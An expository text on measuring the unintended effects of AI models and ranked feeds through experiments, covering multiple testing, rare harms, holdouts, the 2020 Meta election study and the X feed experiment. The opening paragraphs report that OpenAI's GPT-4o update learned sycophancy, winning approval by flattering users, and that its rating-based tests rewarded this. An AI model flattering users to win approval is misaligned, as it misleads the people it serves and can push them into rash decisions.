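Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version, and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process.

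Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Staff recognized the fault over the following weekend as they monitored early usage and feedback from the full user base. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

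The A/B test shared a flaw with the training because both relied partly on users' ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore also do well in the test. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Running the same test on more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have measured sycophancy. A sycophancy score would describe only the model's answers, so to learn whether flattery led people into rash decisions, OpenAI would have had to record what they did afterwards.

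An experiment can find effects only on outcomes that someone recorded. *Machine-Learning Tests for Effects on Multiple Outcomes* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Spiess, 2017) gives an example from housing policy. In 1992, the US Congress funded Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that helped families move to other neighbourhoods, and asked for a report on housing, employment and education, plus any other information officials thought appropriate. Interviews with the families suggested that the biggest change was less trauma and anxiety, because they lived somewhere safer. Later surveys confirmed that effects of this kind were among the most important. Open-ended interviews and complaints can reveal an outcome missing from the causal graph, which a later experiment can measure.

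### Searching many outcomes

Recording more outcomes creates more chances of a false alarm. If an analyst tests 200 outcomes at the 5% level and the model affects none of them, about 10 will look significant by chance. When the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among m outcomes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

which is 34% for 8 outcomes and over 99.99% for 200.

The Bonferroni rule divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 outcomes, an outcome counts as affected only if its p-value is at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This limits the chance of one or more false alarms to 5%, regardless of how the outcomes are related.

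The Benjamini-Hochberg rule instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the outcomes flagged. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/200, and flags that outcome and all those ranked before it. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related. Suppose these are the five smallest of 200 p-values, and all the others exceed their limits:

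| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |

Bonferroni flags one outcome and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four.

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, defends the stricter rule for product experiments at the music service Spotify because most product changes do nothing. He cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from a commercial testing platform, which estimated that about 70% were truly zero and that 18–25% of significant results were false even when companies tested a single outcome correctly. A looser rule would add to these errors, and each one can lead a team to release a useless feature. But Schultzberg says the choice depends on how serious false alarms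 are compared with missed effects. In a search for side effects, a false alarm leads to a follow-up study, while a missed effect may go on harming people, which favours Benjamini-Hochberg for the first pass.

The follow-up study should use data from people who were not in the first study. Suppose the model affects 5 of the 200 outcomes, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Testing every outcome at 5% without correction flags about 4 real effects and 10 false ones. If the analyst writes down those 14 outcomes and tests only them on the new data, again at 5%, the tests confirm about 3 real effects and 0.5 false ones on average. The new data also give a fairer estimate of each effect's size, because chance tends to have exaggerated the effects that stood out in the first study.

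Companies deciding whether to release a feature can require evidence that it does not do too much harm, instead of blocking it only when there is evidence of harm. They choose guardrail metrics, decide how much worsening to tolerate in each, and require evidence that each metric is within that margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) reports simulations in which a metric had truly worsened by the full tolerated margin. An ordinary test for deterioration detected this in 73% of runs, so a company that releases whenever it sees no significant harm would have released the feature in the other 27%. With the guardrail test, it would have released the feature in about 5%.

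Schultzberg argues that guardrails need no Bonferroni correction for this decision, since a feature must pass all of them. If a feature has worsened sleep beyond the margin, it can pass only through an error in the sleep test. Adding more guardrails doesn't make that error more likely, though it does make a harmless feature more likely to fail. He also treats releasing a feature as correct if it truly improves a success metric, even when a guardrail passed by mistake. That rule is unsuitable for detecting side effects, because a feed can increase clicks and also worsen sleep.

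### One test for all outcomes at once

An analyst may first want to know whether the model changed anything. Ludwig and colleagues turn this into a prediction problem. If the analyst can use people's outcomes to predict, better than chance, who had the model in a randomised experiment, the model must have affected some outcome or combination of outcomes.

The analyst randomly splits the participants into two parts and trains any prediction algorithm on one part to guess each person's group from their outcomes. On the other part, the analyst measures the average squared error of the guesses, then repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates the error each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the guesses fit the shuffled labels at least as well as they fit the real ones. The false-alarm rate is exactly 5% at the 5% level, whatever the algorithm and the sample size.

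The prediction test can find changes that comparisons of averages miss. For example, a feed that helped some people sleep and kept others awake could increase the spread of sleep times without changing the average. Ludwig and colleagues simulated experiments with 100 participants and two outcomes. When the treatment increased the spread of both outcomes by half but left their averages unchanged, the prediction test detected the effect 42% of the time. A standard joint test of averages detected it 5.5% of the time, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. The standard test did better when only the averages changed.

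The result is a single p-value, and Ludwig and colleagues describe interpreting the signal as an open challenge. To look for unintended effects, the analyst should also exclude from the algorithm's inputs the objective and any variable that identifies the group by construction. An algorithm given click counts or the order of posts may perfectly identify the people with the ranked feed without providing any information about side effects.

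### How many people a rare harm requires

Some of the worst side effects are rare, and rare outcomes need very large experiments. To compare two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the outcome. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, z₂ is 0.84.

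Suppose a chatbot update doubles the rate of some psychiatric emergency from 1 to 2 in 10,000 users during the study. Then δ = 0.0001. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which averages about 0.00015 over the two groups. So

n = 2 × 0.00015 × 7.85 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

in each group. That many people would produce about 24 emergencies without the update and 47 with it. If the emergency is one of 200 outcomes under a Bonferroni correction, z₁ rises to 3.66 and the requirement to about 610,000 in each group.

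With 10,000 people in each group, the analyst would expect one case in one group and two in the other, so finding no significant difference would be almost no evidence of safety. Even if none of 10,000 people given the update had an emergency, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 (when there are no cases among n people, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n). OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update. A harm to 1 in 10,000 of them would affect 50,000 people, and a small A/B test would not detect it.

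The analyst can follow up fewer users by knowing beforehand who is at risk. If all the emergencies happen to a recognisable tenth of users, the increase to detect among them is from 10 to 20 in 10,000, which requires about 23,500 of them in each group. The company still needs about 470,000 users to find that many, but has to follow up only the tenth at risk. The analyst can instead measure a more common early sign of the harm, but this works only if the sign is a good surrogate for the harm.

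Another reason to compare against an old version as well as the latest one is that effects that add up over several updates take fewer people to detect. If about a quarter of people sleep poorly, detecting a rise of 0.2 percentage points from a single update takes about 736,000 people in each group, while detecting the 4-point rise from 20 such updates takes about 1,800.

### Harm that an average hides

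A model can harm many people even when a large experiment precisely estimates its average effect as zero. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows that even a perfect experiment with unlimited data generally can't identify the share harmed, because we never observe the same person's outcome both with and without the model. The data do limit it, though. Let a be the share of people who sleep well without the feed and b the share who sleep well with it. The share who sleep poorly because of the feed is at least a − b (or zero, if b is larger) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b.

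Splitting people by recorded characteristics tightens these limits. Suppose a fifth of users work shifts:

| | Sleep well without the feed | Sleep well with the feed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 78% | 78% | 0 to 22% |
| Shift workers | 30% | 10% | 20 to 30% |
| Other users | 90% | 95% | 0 to 5% |

Across both groups, the feed harms at least 0.2 × 20% = 4% of all users and at most 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The feed certainly harms some users, even though its average effect is still zero. The larger group benefits on average, but some of its members may still sleep worse because of the feed. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) makes the same point about medicines that help a subgroup overall.

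Tests on the whole sample often miss harm to a minority of participants. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated trials with 2,000 participants in which the treatment harmed a tenth of them and had no effect on the rest. A standard rule for stopping a trial early because of harm, applied halfway through, stopped fewer than 20% of the trials, even when the treatment worsened the harmed group's outcomes by one standard deviation.

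If the analyst knew to look at shift workers, comparing their averages would be enough. Searching for an unknown subgroup brings back the multiple-testing problem, because among hundreds of possible subgroups some will look harmed by chance. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed a method for this search called a causal forest. It estimates

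τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

the average effect among people with recorded characteristics x. A causal tree repeatedly divides people by one characteristic at a time, such as age or hours of work, to separate those with different effects. In each final group, called a leaf, the estimated effect is the average outcome of people with the model minus that of people without it. A forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

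To reduce the risk of mistaking chance variation for an effect, the trees can be "honest", using some people's outcomes to choose the divisions and other people's to estimate the effects. Wager and Athey prove that, under conditions that include overlap at every x, this gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. But honesty leaves less data for each task. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that honesty requires large samples, and cites simulations resembling a randomised trial in which forests without honesty did better.

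Adam and colleagues use such estimates to improve the stopping rule. Their method calculates the probability that the treatment harms each participant, without using that participant's own outcome, and gives more weight to those more likely to be harmed. They prove that, with enough data, the method stops a trial more often than the ordinary rule does when the treatment harms only some participants.

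A causal forest can divide people only by characteristics in the data. If the feed harms people with a history of insomnia but the company has recorded only age and country, the harmed group will be spread across the leaves and may not show up in any of them. The method also needs reasonably common outcomes. For an emergency that affects 1 in 10,000 people, a leaf with 1,000 people would contain 0.1 cases on average, so the analyst has to specify the vulnerable group in advance, using the causal graph or complaints.

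## Randomised experiments run by the operator

A company that operates a model decides who gets it, so it can remove confounding by assigning the model at random. The analyst can then attribute a difference between those who got the model and those who didn't to the model itself, provided the randomisation worked and the company kept to the plan.

### Setting up the experiment

The analyst first chooses the unit of randomisation, which is what gets assigned at random, such as people, visits, shops or whole cities. To study sleep, the company should randomise people. If the app randomised each visit instead, most people would get both feeds within a week, and nobody could tell which one had kept them awake. The analysis should use the same unit as the randomisation. Thirty visits by one person aren't independent observations, and treating them as if they were usually makes the standard error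 too small.

To test a model that is already in use, the company withholds it from a randomly chosen group of people, called a holdout. A holdout for a single update usually ends when the company decides whether to release the update. A long-running holdout stays without the model through many updates, so it can reveal harm that builds up too slowly for any one test to detect. However, engineers have to maintain the old version, and the people in the holdout miss any improvements.

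Most experiments are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, depending on how people use the service. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

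Before looking at any outcome, the analyst checks that the group sizes match the plan. Suppose a lottery with even odds puts 49,400 people in the ranked-feed group and 50,600 in a group whose feed shows the newest posts first. The standard deviation of each group's size is √(100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 158, so each group is 3.8 standard deviations from the planned 50,000. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 7,000 experiments. A fault is more likely, such as an app that crashes on old phones before it records the visit. If 1,200 people are missing from the ranked-feed group and all of them sleep poorly, the group's measured rate of poor sleep will be 25.2% instead of 27%. If the rate in the other group is 25%, the fault reduces the feed's measured effect from 2 percentage points to 0.2.

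Faults in randomisation can go unnoticed for years. The Upworthy Research Archive, described in a 2021 paper, holds 32,487 experiments in US media. A 2024 correction to the paper reports a randomisation imbalance that two researchers had pointed out.

If the sizes are right, the analyst compares everyone as assigned, including people who switched the ranked feed off or stopped using the app. This comparison gives the intention-to-treat effect. Leaving out those who quit could bias the result, because the feed may have influenced who quit. The estimate is the difference between the two groups' means, and its standard error is

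√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the outcome in the two groups and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. Suppose each group has 50,000 people, and the company surveys 5,000 from each about their sleep:

| Outcome | Ranked feed | Newest first | Difference (95% interval) | Worst change tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per day (objective) | 12.0 | 10.0 | +2.0 (1.8 to 2.2) | |
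| People who sleep poorly | 27% | 25% | +2.0 points (0.3 to 3.7) | +1 point |
| People who close their account | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.1 points (−0.03 to 0.23) | +0.3 points |

For sleep, the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73/5,000 + 0.25 × 0.75/5,000), or about 0.88 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Sleep and account closures are guardrail metrics. Account closures pass because the whole interval lies below the tolerated change. Sleep fails, although a company that measured only clicks would have called the feed a success.

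Guardrail metrics work best when the company measures them the same way in both groups and, if possible, outside the product, since an in-app survey can create a false difference between the groups. Emailing the survey to a random sample of everyone assigned to either group avoids this problem, as long as the feed doesn't affect who replies.

### Twitter's long-running holdout

When Twitter began using machine learning to rank its Home timeline in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of accounts. People in this holdout continued to see tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. The comparison group was a random 4% of accounts with the ranked timeline. New accounts were randomly assigned in the same way. People in the ranked group who temporarily switched ranking off still counted as part of it, so the comparison was by intention to treat. By 2020, the holdout included nearly 2 million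 accounts active each day.

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used the experiment to study which politicians benefited from ranking. Twitter had trained its models to predict likes, retweets and replies, so any advantage to a party was outside their objective. For a set of tweets on a given day, Huszár and colleagues defined amplification as

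[ (R + 1) / (4 × (H + 1)) − 1 ] × 100%

where R is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the tweets, and H is the number in the holdout. Seeing a tweet meant that at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. The 4 corrects for the ranked group being four times as large. If 8,000 people in the ranked group and 1,000 in the holdout saw a party's tweets, amplification would be about 100%, meaning that ranking doubled the party's reach.

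They applied the measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, in some cases by more than 200%. Some of this increase might come from people scrolling for longer when the timeline is ranked, since the measure counted anyone who saw even one tweet, but longer scrolling would less easily explain the differences between parties. In the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the UK (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). In Germany, the difference was not significant. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

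When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, party made no detectable difference to amplification. This is compatible with the party-level result because politicians share audiences. Suppose that two members of a party each reach 100 people without ranking, with no overlap, and 200 people each with ranking. Each politician's amplification is 100%. If ranking shows them to 400 different people, the party's amplification is also 100%, but if it shows both to the same 200 people, the party still reaches only 200 and its amplification is zero.

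Members of the holdout still saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had chosen to share. Huszár and colleagues expect that this interference made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the study compares the newest-first timeline with the ranking in use in 2020, rather than with a single version that ran from 2016. Twitter had to approve the study before publication, although Huszár and colleagues say the company's reviewers asked for no changes.

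Amplification measures what appeared on people's screens, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind. If Labour supporters often reply angrily to Conservative politicians, a model trained to predict replies would show them more Conservative tweets. Conservative amplification would rise, while the people seeing those tweets might become more firmly Labour. To measure changes in opinion, Twitter would have had to survey both groups in the experiment.

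### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that included user surveys. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers randomly moved some consenting users to a newest-first feed, while others kept the usual ranked feed. Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the lead academics had the final say over the paper's text.

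The newest-first feed changed what people saw. The figures below come from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, which one of the project's leaders co-directs.

| Type of content | Change on Facebook | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
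| Uncivil | −43% | no decrease |

These are relative changes, and some start from a low base. Untrustworthy sources supplied only 2.6% of the average participant's Facebook feed and 1.3% of the Instagram feed. The newest-first feed also reduced time spent on the platforms by about a fifth. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, while those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more.

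Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, on polarisation over issues or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The 95% interval for affective polarisation was roughly 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Affective polarisation in the United States had risen by about 1.1 standard deviations in the previous 40 years, or nearly 0.03 a year. The experiment could therefore rule out a dramatic change within three months, but it could have missed one as large as the average annual rise nationally.

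The experiment also measured the effect of taking ranking away from people who had used it for years, which may differ from the effect of introducing it. In a 2023 experiment on X, some political opinions shifted when people switched to the algorithmic feed but not when they switched away from it. Participants' friends kept their usual feeds, and the participants were volunteers who used the platforms more than most. The researchers weighted their main results to represent US users in general, and *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* points out that this made the estimates less precise.

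### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

The comparison group saw Facebook's usual ranked feed, which Facebook was changing during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed in that period. These were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election on 3 November, and the study did not report them.

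Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. This is essentially the table's 68.8% increase with the comparison reversed, since 1/1.688 is about 0.59. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They conclude that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

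A rough calculation shows how large that portion could be. Suppose the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the study and left the newest-first feed alone. Without them, the ranked feed's share would have been 0.591/0.76 = 0.78 of the newest-first feed's, or 22% lower, which is about half the observed gap. The study began on 24 September, nearly six weeks before the election, so changes made after polling day could not have affected all of it.

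The 24% estimate is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it compares Facebook with itself at different times. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their period only partly overlaps with the study, that they defined untrustworthy sources differently, and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected the estimate. The fall they measured also spans periods when some of the measures were on and periods when they were off, so their calculation can't isolate the measures' effect. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson co-wrote. On 30 November, Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud, and it resumed after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. It also lifted some measures against hate speech and incitement in early December. In the abstract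 of the version published in *Science*, also titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues nevertheless claim to demonstrate that the measures reduced misinformation in the comparison group.

Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. They said they had already cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had also acknowledged that the results might have differed with another ranking system. That caveat covers the general problem, but readers could not learn from it that the ranking had changed during the study. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* makes the same complaint about the project's other papers. *Science* published a correction by Guess and colleagues (2024) that December.

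The randomised comparison is still valid despite this criticism. Both groups lived through the same election, so the differences between them show the effect of replacing the ranking Facebook used that autumn with a newest-first feed, but not how much untrustworthy content Facebook's ordinary ranking would have kept out. The newest-first feed might also have reduced incivility by more than 43% in a normal season, because some of the emergency measures demoted suspected hate speech in the ranked feed.

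The null result on attitudes applies to the same unusual ranking, but another experiment from the project supports it. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months and found no measurable effect on the preregistered outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. A moderate change in the amount of untrustworthy content in the comparison feed therefore probably didn't hide a large short-term effect on attitudes. Because this experiment took place during the same election, it can't show the effects of years of exposure.

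An operator could prevent this kind of dispute by adding a third random group whose ranking stays frozen for the whole study. Comparing the frozen ranking with the current one would measure the effect of any emergency changes. If freezing the ranking would be unsafe, the operator could at least give researchers a dated list of changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that, without such disclosure, a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better.

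### Effects that outlast the test

Even with a fixed model, the effect at two weeks may differ from the effect at two years. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought effects on business outcomes rarely change sign over time. Netflix, for example, found that in 95% of 200 experiments it would have made the same decision about launching a feature at two weeks as at two months. But systematic evidence is scarce, because companies run few long experiments and tend to stop them early if the results are obviously bad.

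Known cases in which an effect reverses over time often involve content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote poor-quality posts, such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The one-month results alone would have supported removing the quality terms. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only its most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site than the comparison group at first, but more after a year.

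Advertising provides the best-known example of a slow effect. When a search engine shows more ads, people click on more of them at first, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. An experimenter can separate this learning from the immediate effect of more ads by showing one group more ads than another for three months, then showing both groups the same ads for a week. If the first group clicks 5% less often in that week, the difference must come from what its members learned, because the ads no longer differ.

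Google measured how its users learned to ignore or notice ads in a series of long experiments, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang described in 2015. As Sigerson and colleagues report, the effects in these experiments followed a simple exponential curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. Such a curve has the form

effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where L is the eventual effect and τ sets how long it takes to develop. If people eventually click on 10% fewer ads and τ is 60 days, the reduction is 2.1% after two weeks, 6.3% after two months and 9.5% after six months, so a two-week test would detect about a fifth of the eventual effect. Fitting the curve early is risky, because the first few weeks contain little information about where it will level off. In some of Google's experiments on mobile ads, learned effects were still growing after many weeks. At the music service Pandora,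 the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year.

### Predicting the long-run effect

Companies rarely want to wait a year for an answer, so they try to predict long-run effects from short-run ones. The simplest prediction is the short-run effect on the same outcome, which Sigerson and colleagues call an autosurrogate. It is often hard to improve on, but some outcomes, such as a year of insomnia, have no short-run version.

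A surrogate index combines several short-run outcomes. Using older records, the analyst fits a model that predicts the long-run outcome Y from short-run outcomes S and background characteristics X:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The analyst then calculates μ for everyone in the new experiment and subtracts its average in the group without the model from its average in the group with it. For example, suppose that in older records 40% of people who scrolled late at night slept poorly a year later, compared with 20% of others. In the new experiment, 35% of people with the ranked feed scroll late after a month, compared with 25% of those without it. The average μ, which is the predicted share who will sleep poorly in a year, is 0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 20% = 27% with the feed and 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25% without it. The estimated effect of the feed is therefore an increase of 2 percentage points.

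*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this calculation. The experiment must have no confounding, which the lottery ensures. Comparability requires the relationship between short-run and long-run outcomes to be the same in the older records as in the experiment. Surrogacy, the most demanding assumption, requires that once the analyst knows S and X, knowing whether a person had the model adds nothing to the prediction of Y. Here, two people with the same background who scroll equally late must be equally likely to sleep poorly next year, whichever feed they have.

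Surrogacy fails if the feed affects sleep other than through late scrolling. If upsetting posts read at lunchtime also cause poor sleep in another 3% of users, the true effect is 5 percentage points, but the index still predicts 2. The risk is greater when the model stays in use after the test, because it can keep affecting people in ways that their first month of behaviour doesn't reflect. Recording more short-run outcomes, such as mood, can help capture more of these routes.

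It may not help with the other problem, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Even if the whole effect passes through the short-run outcomes, something unrecorded may affect both these and the long-run outcome. Shift workers, for example, scroll late and also sleep badly for other reasons. If late scrolling causes only half of the 20-point gap in the older records, the feed's true effect is 1 point instead of 2. Large enough errors of this kind can make the index predict the wrong direction, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A change could increase engagement this week but drive people away over the year. The index would wrongly predict that they will stay, because engaged people usually do.

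The surrogate index has worked in some business settings. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes from Netflix's experiments that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more, shorter tests outweighs the loss of reliability. On Pandora, however, estimates of long-term effects based on observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

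Sigerson and colleagues warn that the index's confidence intervals can be too narrow because they leave out errors from confounding. An index can also stop working once staff try to raise it. For example, if people who return after seven days tend to stay for months, a team could send everyone a notification on the seventh day and increase returns without making anyone more likely to stay. For these reasons, the workshop's participants preferred to learn the relationship from past experiments where they could, and agreed that validating an index requires some long experiments.

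Companies can build and test an index using their years of records on revenue and retention. A company that has never asked its users about sleep would first have to keep a holdout group and survey both that group and other users for a year before it could build an index for sleep.

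## Experiments and audits run without the operator's help

Outsiders can't put a company's users into a holdout, and the company may never ask its users about sleep or politics. Researchers instead vary what people see by paying users to change a setting, altering the feed inside the user's browser, running automated accounts, or assigning volunteers to use a chatbot in a particular way. Independent studies usually have smaller samples and no access to the company's logs, but researchers can choose which outcomes to measure and publish whatever they find.

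### Paying people to change a setting

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without X's cooperation. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited people in the United States who said they used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and offered $2.50 for keeping to it and returning for a second survey. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed that survey.

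Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers had two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, they compared those assigned to switch with those assigned to stay, which gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off. The table shows intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations.

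| Outcome | Switching on (95% interval) | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (p = 0.08) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 (p = 0.15) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 (p = 0.99) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 (p = 0.77) |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 (p = 0.45) |
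| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (p = 0.82) | 0.00 (p = 0.88) |

Switching on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (interval 0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably (1.8 to 13.0). The shifts seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

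Some participants did not keep to their assigned feed. In the second survey, 85.4% said they had complied always or most of the time. Participants were paid to comply, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but the researchers could check the setting directly for those who ran a browser extension, and 89.2% of that group had their assigned feed.

Non-compliance makes the intention-to-treat effect smaller than the effect of using the feed. To estimate the effect on people who comply, the analyst divides the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use that the assignment produced. If 85.4% of each group complied and the rest used the other feed, then 85.4% of one group and 14.6% of the other used the algorithmic feed. The difference is 70.8 points, so the 5.5-point effect becomes 5.5/0.708 = 7.8 points. This calculation assumes that the assignment affected people only through the feed they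 used, and that nobody would have used the opposite feed whichever one they were assigned. Gauthier and colleagues describe their estimates for compliers as very similar to the intention-to-treat effects, and a difference of about 2 points is small when the interval is more than 9 points wide.

Dropout threatens the comparison more seriously, because it can undo the randomisation. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 1,078 (17.8%) did not complete the second. The paper reports a higher attrition rate, about 21.8%, perhaps because it counts people who were assigned a feed but never finished the first survey. The rate was nearly the same for the two assigned feeds (21.7% and 21.9%), but people assigned to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than people assigned to stay (22.7% against 20.9%).

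Lee bounds show how much such a gap could change the estimated effect. The method removes the excess people from the group with less dropout, choosing them to make the effect as small or as large as possible. Here 79.1% of stayers and 77.3% of switchers remained, so the excess is 1.8/79.1, or about 2.3% of the remaining stayers. About 20% of chronological-feed stayers called the Trump investigations unacceptable. If none of the excess stayers did, removing them raises that share by about half a point and reduces the effect from 5.5 to about 5 points. This rough version uses dropout rates for the whole sample and assumes that no one remained in the study because they had to switch. Gauthier and colleagues conclude from the full calculation that dropout doesn't explain their results.

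### What switching a model off can miss

The 2020 Meta experiment also found no effect on political attitudes when it took ranking away. To see why this may not reveal what ranking did in the first place, write Y(past, present) for a person's outcome given the feed they used before the study and the feed they use during it. The two experiments on X estimate

effect of introducing the algorithm = Y(off, on) − Y(off, off)

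effect of still having it = Y(on, on) − Y(on, off)

averaged over the people who started with each feed. The results can differ whenever past exposure has a lasting effect, just as late bedtimes could outlast a ranked feed. On X, the algorithm might lead people to follow political activists whom they keep following after they switch it off.

Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this mechanism. Their browser extension collected the first 100 posts each participant would have seen in either feed. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more with a conservative slant. Switching the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative activists (by 0.18 standard deviations, interval 0.05 to 0.32), but switching it off did not significantly change whom people followed.

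These new follows changed the chronological feed too. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had kept the chronological feed. The same comparison before the experiment showed no such difference. Followed accounts are therefore a plausible mediator of the algorithm's effects, and one that remains after the algorithm is switched off.

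### Do the two groups simply differ?

A significant effect in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the effects differ, since chance can put two similar effects on opposite sides of the significance threshold. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the combined index of political attitudes would have fallen by 0.124 standard deviations, but it rose by 0.017. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023. Because the two estimates come from different people, the standard error of their sum is

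√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

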